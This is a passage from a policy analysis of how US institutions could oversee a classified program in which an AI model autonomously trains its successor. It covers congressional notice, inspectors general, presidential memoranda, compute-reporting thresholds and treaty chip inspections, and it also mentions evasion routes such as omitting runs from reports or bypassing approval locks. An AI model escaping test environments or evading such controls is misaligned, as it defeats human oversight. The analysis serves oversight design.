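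The Pentagon has also become more secretive about its AI office, now renamed the Super Intelligence Office. In November experts urged it to publish more about the office, as the office's predecessor had done (Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). If the office began funding successor training, the public would be less likely to find out.

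The arrangement is best described as informal regulation led by security officials, but it could make a later takeover easier. The NSA is learning which companies have the most capable models and how to test them, and a government planning its own program would need to know both. For now, the order says that access to models should come with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, which could prevent the government from using the models to train a successor. Those conditions are not in any statute, so the President could loosen them without asking Congress, though a company could then refuse to take part.

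## Oversight that could reach classified AI research

Suppose a president loosened those conditions, and a nuclear weapons laboratory let an AI model train its successor in a classified data center. The run takes three months, and no person approves the main steps. The public would probably hear nothing, but American law lets a few outsiders see into secret programs. How well they could oversee this research depends on what they can see, whether they see it before the run ends, and whether they can stop the run.

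### Notice to Congress and inspectors general

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. If the NSA planned the run and considered it significant, the committees should hear beforehand. If the weapons laboratory did it as ordinary research, it might not count as intelligence work. The committees can question officials and try to cut the money from the next annual bill, but they can't veto a project. Presidents have also withheld information from them. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to notify Congress. Congress found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales.

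Much secret military research takes place in special access programs, which have stricter secrecy rules than ordinary classified work. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees about a new program at least 30 days before it begins, and must report on existing ones every year. A similar law covers the nuclear weapons laboratories. For its most sensitive programs, the Pentagon can limit the details to eight people, the chair and senior minority member of each of four committees.

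If the run needed a new program, these members would have 30 days to object. If officials added it to an existing program, Congress might learn of it only from the next annual report. A three-month run that began on a random date would have about a 75% chance of ending before that report.

Members of Congress also depend on what officials know. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told them that the A-12, a secret Navy attack plane, was on schedule. Weeks later the contractors admitted that it was late and over budget, and Cheney canceled it in January 1991.

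Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can examine records and interview staff without waiting for a program to report. They can't stop a research run, and the defense secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive matters but must explain the decision to Congress. They are also easy to remove. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

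Staff complaints may be the fastest way to alert Congress. An intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. An engineer who complained in the first week of the run could therefore reach Congress with about two months left. But in 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence missed the seven-day deadline for a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the committees received it more than three weeks late.

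### Rules from the president and the Pentagon

In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, President Biden told the Commerce Department's AI institute, now CAISI, to seek voluntary tests of private companies' models, partly to learn whether the models could automate the development of other dangerous models. An accompanying framework banned some government uses of AI and required safeguards for others. Neither document required agencies to get approval for their own training runs, though the White House also issued a classified annex.

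Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed security agencies to make advanced models widely available. Under NSPM-11, agencies normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but they can develop their own when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The memorandum also calls for a plan to commission high-security AI computing facilities, which a state program would need.

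NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. An official could argue that letting an AI system train its successor autonomously breaks this rule. But agency heads judge their own compliance, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue. It doesn't mention automated AI research, although the new classified annex it ordered might.

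The memorandum could even weaken one outside check. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during a war. But a company that saw its model behaving dangerously in a government laboratory could raise the alarm and still might not be able to switch the model off.

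The privacy group EPIC sees the memorandum as a retreat from safeguards (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026), while Klare thinks that it and the June executive order show more caution than Trump's earlier policy (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). The change makes little difference to successor training, because the public text of the old memorandum didn't require approval for it either.

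The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons requires testing and ways for people to intervene if a weapon behaves unexpectedly, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senior officials must also review some weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. A limit on successor training would need a similarly early review. But the directive covers weapons, not research agents in data centers, and it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

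NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried rewrite could shorten testing (Gallego (2026)). Each annual review would give the Pentagon a chance to add research systems to the directive or to weaken it.

### The defense and intelligence bills

The defense authorization act for 2026 deals more directly with very advanced AI by creating a committee of senior Pentagon leaders to study artificial general intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The committee must track both American and foreign progress, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. It could notice that a government laboratory was close to autonomous successor training and recommend a rule, but it couldn't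 halt the work. The same act requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and lawfulness of the AI it buys or builds, Lawfare reports. This would presumably cover an agency's own successor model, though the agency itself would do the checking.

For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more detailed rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), people would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, and AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository covered research systems, an escape from a test environment should be recorded there, but only after it happened. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test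 these systems.

The bill has moved slowly. In July a Senate vote to end debate on taking it up failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only committee approval (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

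If Congress merely declines to authorize an AI program, the Pentagon may start it anyway under powers it already has. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a November 30 memo about a planned drone command. Officials wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

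The intelligence bills for 2027 would also increase oversight. *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the House version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their inspector general new authority. Capitol Releases reports that the Senate version includes amendments by Senator Mark Kelly on informing Congress about how the agencies deploy AI. Like most of the defense provisions, these measures mainly concern how agencies use AI. None of the provisions described here would require an agency to ask permission before letting a model train its successor.

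### The Safety Board at the weapons plants

The nuclear weapons plants have had permanent outside inspectors for more than three decades. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee nuclear safety at the Energy Department, which otherwise regulated itself. The president appoints the Board's five members, who must be nuclear safety experts, and the Senate confirms them. The Board's cleared staff read internal safety studies, and some of them work permanently at the main sites. The Board can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it can't fine anyone or close a plant.

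When the Board finds a serious problem, it sends the energy secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments. It then publishes the final version, and the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it. If the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to write a plan. These steps add up to 165 days, so a three-month training run would end long before the plan was due. In an emergency the Board can go to the president, who decides what to do.

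The Board has issued about 60 recommendations, and the department has accepted most of them. In 2009 the Board warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the guideline dose of radiation. The department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened the building, but more than ten years later the Board was still pressing for better ventilation. In 2019 the department rejected a recommendation about tritium facilities in South Carolina, and the Board could only repeat its warning in public.

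Officials have tried several times to weaken the Board. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed abolishing it. The next year the Energy Department issued an order that let staff withhold documents about decisions still under discussion. The order also excluded plant workers from its definition of the public that the Board protects. Congress responded in December 2019 with a law guaranteeing "prompt and unfettered access" and confirming that the Board's work includes worker safety. Even with that access, the Board lost its ability to issue recommendations in early 2025, when unfilled vacancies left it without the required quorum of three.

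Inspectors for a similar AI board would need to see the instructions given to AI agents, the logs of what the agents did, and the name of whoever approved each large run. Deadlines would have to be in days, and the run would have to stay paused until the agency replied. Publicity would work less well. The Board can publish a warning about an earthquake because the public knows the plutonium building exists, but an AI program's existence might be secret. In that case, the AI board could send its full findings to cleared members of Congress and publish only the number of warnings that an agency had rejected.

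### Evaluators, approval by Congress and reports of training runs

Several proposals would give outsiders with security clearances a role without creating a new board. The simplest is to let cleared evaluators test the models. They could find out whether a successor model tries to escape or helps with cyberattacks, but testing a finished model wouldn't show whether people had approved the steps of its training. To check that, they would need the training logs and access during the run. They could stop the run only if the law made their approval a condition of continuing.

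Evaluators also need a suitable employer. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. CAISI is independent of the Pentagon but answers to the same president, who could order it to approve the run.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* would have Congress decide whether the government can use AI systems for certain sensitive work, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. The idea comes from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, but both houses would have to pass an ordinary law for each approval. Congress would first ban AI from this work. To get a system approved, the president would have to submit a description of the model, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could change the terms before approving it. Officials and suppliers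 who deliberately broke the ban could face criminal charges.

LawAI's reasoning for its proposal applies well to secret AI research. Like Forethought, LawAI fears a workforce of AI systems that always obey. If a few such systems did the work of a whole department, their design would matter at least as much as who was in charge. In a secret training program, replacing staff with these systems would also leave few people who could complain to an inspector general.

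As written, though, the LawAI proposal would let the laboratory's run go ahead. It approves testing and development in advance, because agencies can't present a system to Congress until they have built one, and it recommends generous funding for that stage. To cover successor training, Congress would have to list it as a separate restricted activity and exclude it from the general permission for development. Congress can also take months to pass even an urgent bill, which could be acceptable for approving a research program that will last years but not for deciding on every run.

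The congressional AI research office that LawAI suggests could be useful even without the approval system. It would have cleared staff, secure computers, and separate teams for the majority and minority parties. Members of Congress who now hear about a secret program from the agency that runs it could ask their own experts whether the agency's description was complete.

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for guardrails in the 2027 defense act to ensure that the department protects safety, ethics and its legal obligations "in developing" military AI. That wording covers an earlier stage than rules on use do. To affect the training of successor systems, a guardrail would also have to name that activity and specify who must approve it.

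Congress could instead require agencies to report large training runs in classified facilities. A report might go to the relevant committees and a cleared inspector 30 days before a run. It would give the planned amount of computing, the location, the model in charge of the work and the people who must approve each step. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would catch big runs. If each chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a run on 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in:

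10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days

But this threshold would miss much automated research. A laboratory with 10,000 such chips could perform more than 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year by running agents and small experiments, with no single run near the threshold. Agencies should also have to report a program's total computing and whether AI systems choose its experiments. An agency could still hide a run by leaving it out of its report, so an inspector would need to compare the reports with electricity bills and machine logs.

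### Inspection between states

Governments that agreed to limit successor training would have to check one another's laboratories. Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared cameras can estimate how much heat a site gives off. Trade records and spies may show where chips went. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' computing power without their help.

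These methods could probably find a site with 100,000 chips, which would need around 150 megawatts. A thousand chips need only one or two megawatts, about as much as a large hospital, and could sit in an ordinary building. Even at a large site, outside monitoring can reveal the computing capacity but not what the machines are doing.

Inspectors inside a data center could learn more. They could count the chips and check how the cables connect them, because a large training run needs fast links between thousands of chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat short parts of it to see whether they produced the same snapshots. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of a country's declared chips took part in an illegal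 run and inspectors checked *n* chips at random:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>

If the run used 1% of the chips, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching it. This works only if the chips are on the inspectors' list and owners can't tamper with the snapshots. The technology also needs much more development. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry lead a consortium to build prototypes and, eventually, a fully verifiable data center.

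Automated research is harder to recognize than a training run, because an agent that designs a better training method can use the same model and chips as one that writes a shopping website. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the agents' instructions or trust software that classified them. A military would be very reluctant to let foreigners do either.

Nuclear inspections already have a similar gap for military work. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that they are not making bombs. But the standard agreement, written in the early 1970s, lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, mainly submarine reactors. The country must promise not to use the material in a bomb, and it must tell the agency how much it has withdrawn. The agency has no right to approve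 the military project or to receive classified information about it. Inspections resume only when the material returns to peaceful use.

No country has yet used this exception, though Australia and Brazil both plan to operate nuclear submarines. It could cover a large amount of material, since an American submarine's reactor may contain several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. Australia would reduce the risk by receiving its reactors as sealed units that it couldn't easily open.

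A similar exception in an AI treaty would be more damaging, because chips need no conversion before someone can misuse them. Suppose a country declared a million chips and withdrew 10% for military work. Inspectors could check the other 900,000 perfectly and still miss a 12-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the withdrawn chips. A treaty could limit the number of withdrawn chips, or require cables too slow to join them for a large run. Inspectors could check both without reading any military data.

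Militaries have accepted intrusive inspections when their rivals accepted them too. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian officers visited each other's nuclear bases to count warheads, which the host country could keep covered. They made more than 300 visits before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. Research projects are harder to inspect than warheads, but these visits show that secret sites can admit some foreign inspectors.

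### Stopping a run or finding out about it

The table applies each mechanism to the laboratory's three-month run. The last column assumes that Congress or a treaty has already banned autonomous successor training.

| Mechanism | Who could learn of the run | When | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to intelligence committees | Committee members, sometimes only party and committee leaders | Before the run, if the agency reports it | None directly |
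| Special access reports | Defense committees, or eight members | 30 days before a new program, otherwise once a year | None directly |
| Inspectors general | Cleared investigators | After a complaint or during an audit | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon officials | Before development, for some weapons | Doesn't cover the run |
| A board like the one at the weapons plants | Cleared resident experts | During the run | None |
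| Evaluators with approval power | Cleared testers | Before and during the run | Yes, if the law requires their consent |
| Approval by both houses | Congress and its own experts | Before the program starts | Yes, if the law covers development |
| Reports of large runs | Committees and an inspector | Before the run | None |
| Treaty inspections | Foreign inspectors | During or after the run | None directly |

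Congress can turn some of these warnings into real control by attaching conditions to money, though officials sometimes break such conditions. In 2014 the law barred the Pentagon from spending money to transfer prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay unless it gave Congress 30 days' notice. That May the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier. It didn't give the notice because it thought the soldier's life was in danger. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken both this law and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. Nobody faced charges. A president who believed that China was about to build superintelligence might likewise think the danger justified ignoring a ban on successor training.

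The strongest arrangement would combine a ban on federal spending on automated AI research with inspectors who must approve each exception before the work starts. Software in a classified data center could also block any large run until a cleared inspector entered a code. The laboratory's engineers could probably bypass this lock, but only deliberately and at the risk of leaving evidence. Criminal penalties for staff and contractors would make it harder for a director to find people willing to help evade the ban.

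Mechanisms that only reveal a breach are still useful before a program becomes routine. A committee that learned of the laboratory's run in its second week could demand a hearing and threaten next year's budget. Treaty inspectors would have even less direct power, since no foreign official can switch off an American or Chinese data center. A country that discovered a violation could impose sanctions or resume its own research. Fear of that response might deter a government from cheating, but only if inspectors were likely to find the run before it produced a model that gave the cheater a decisive lead.
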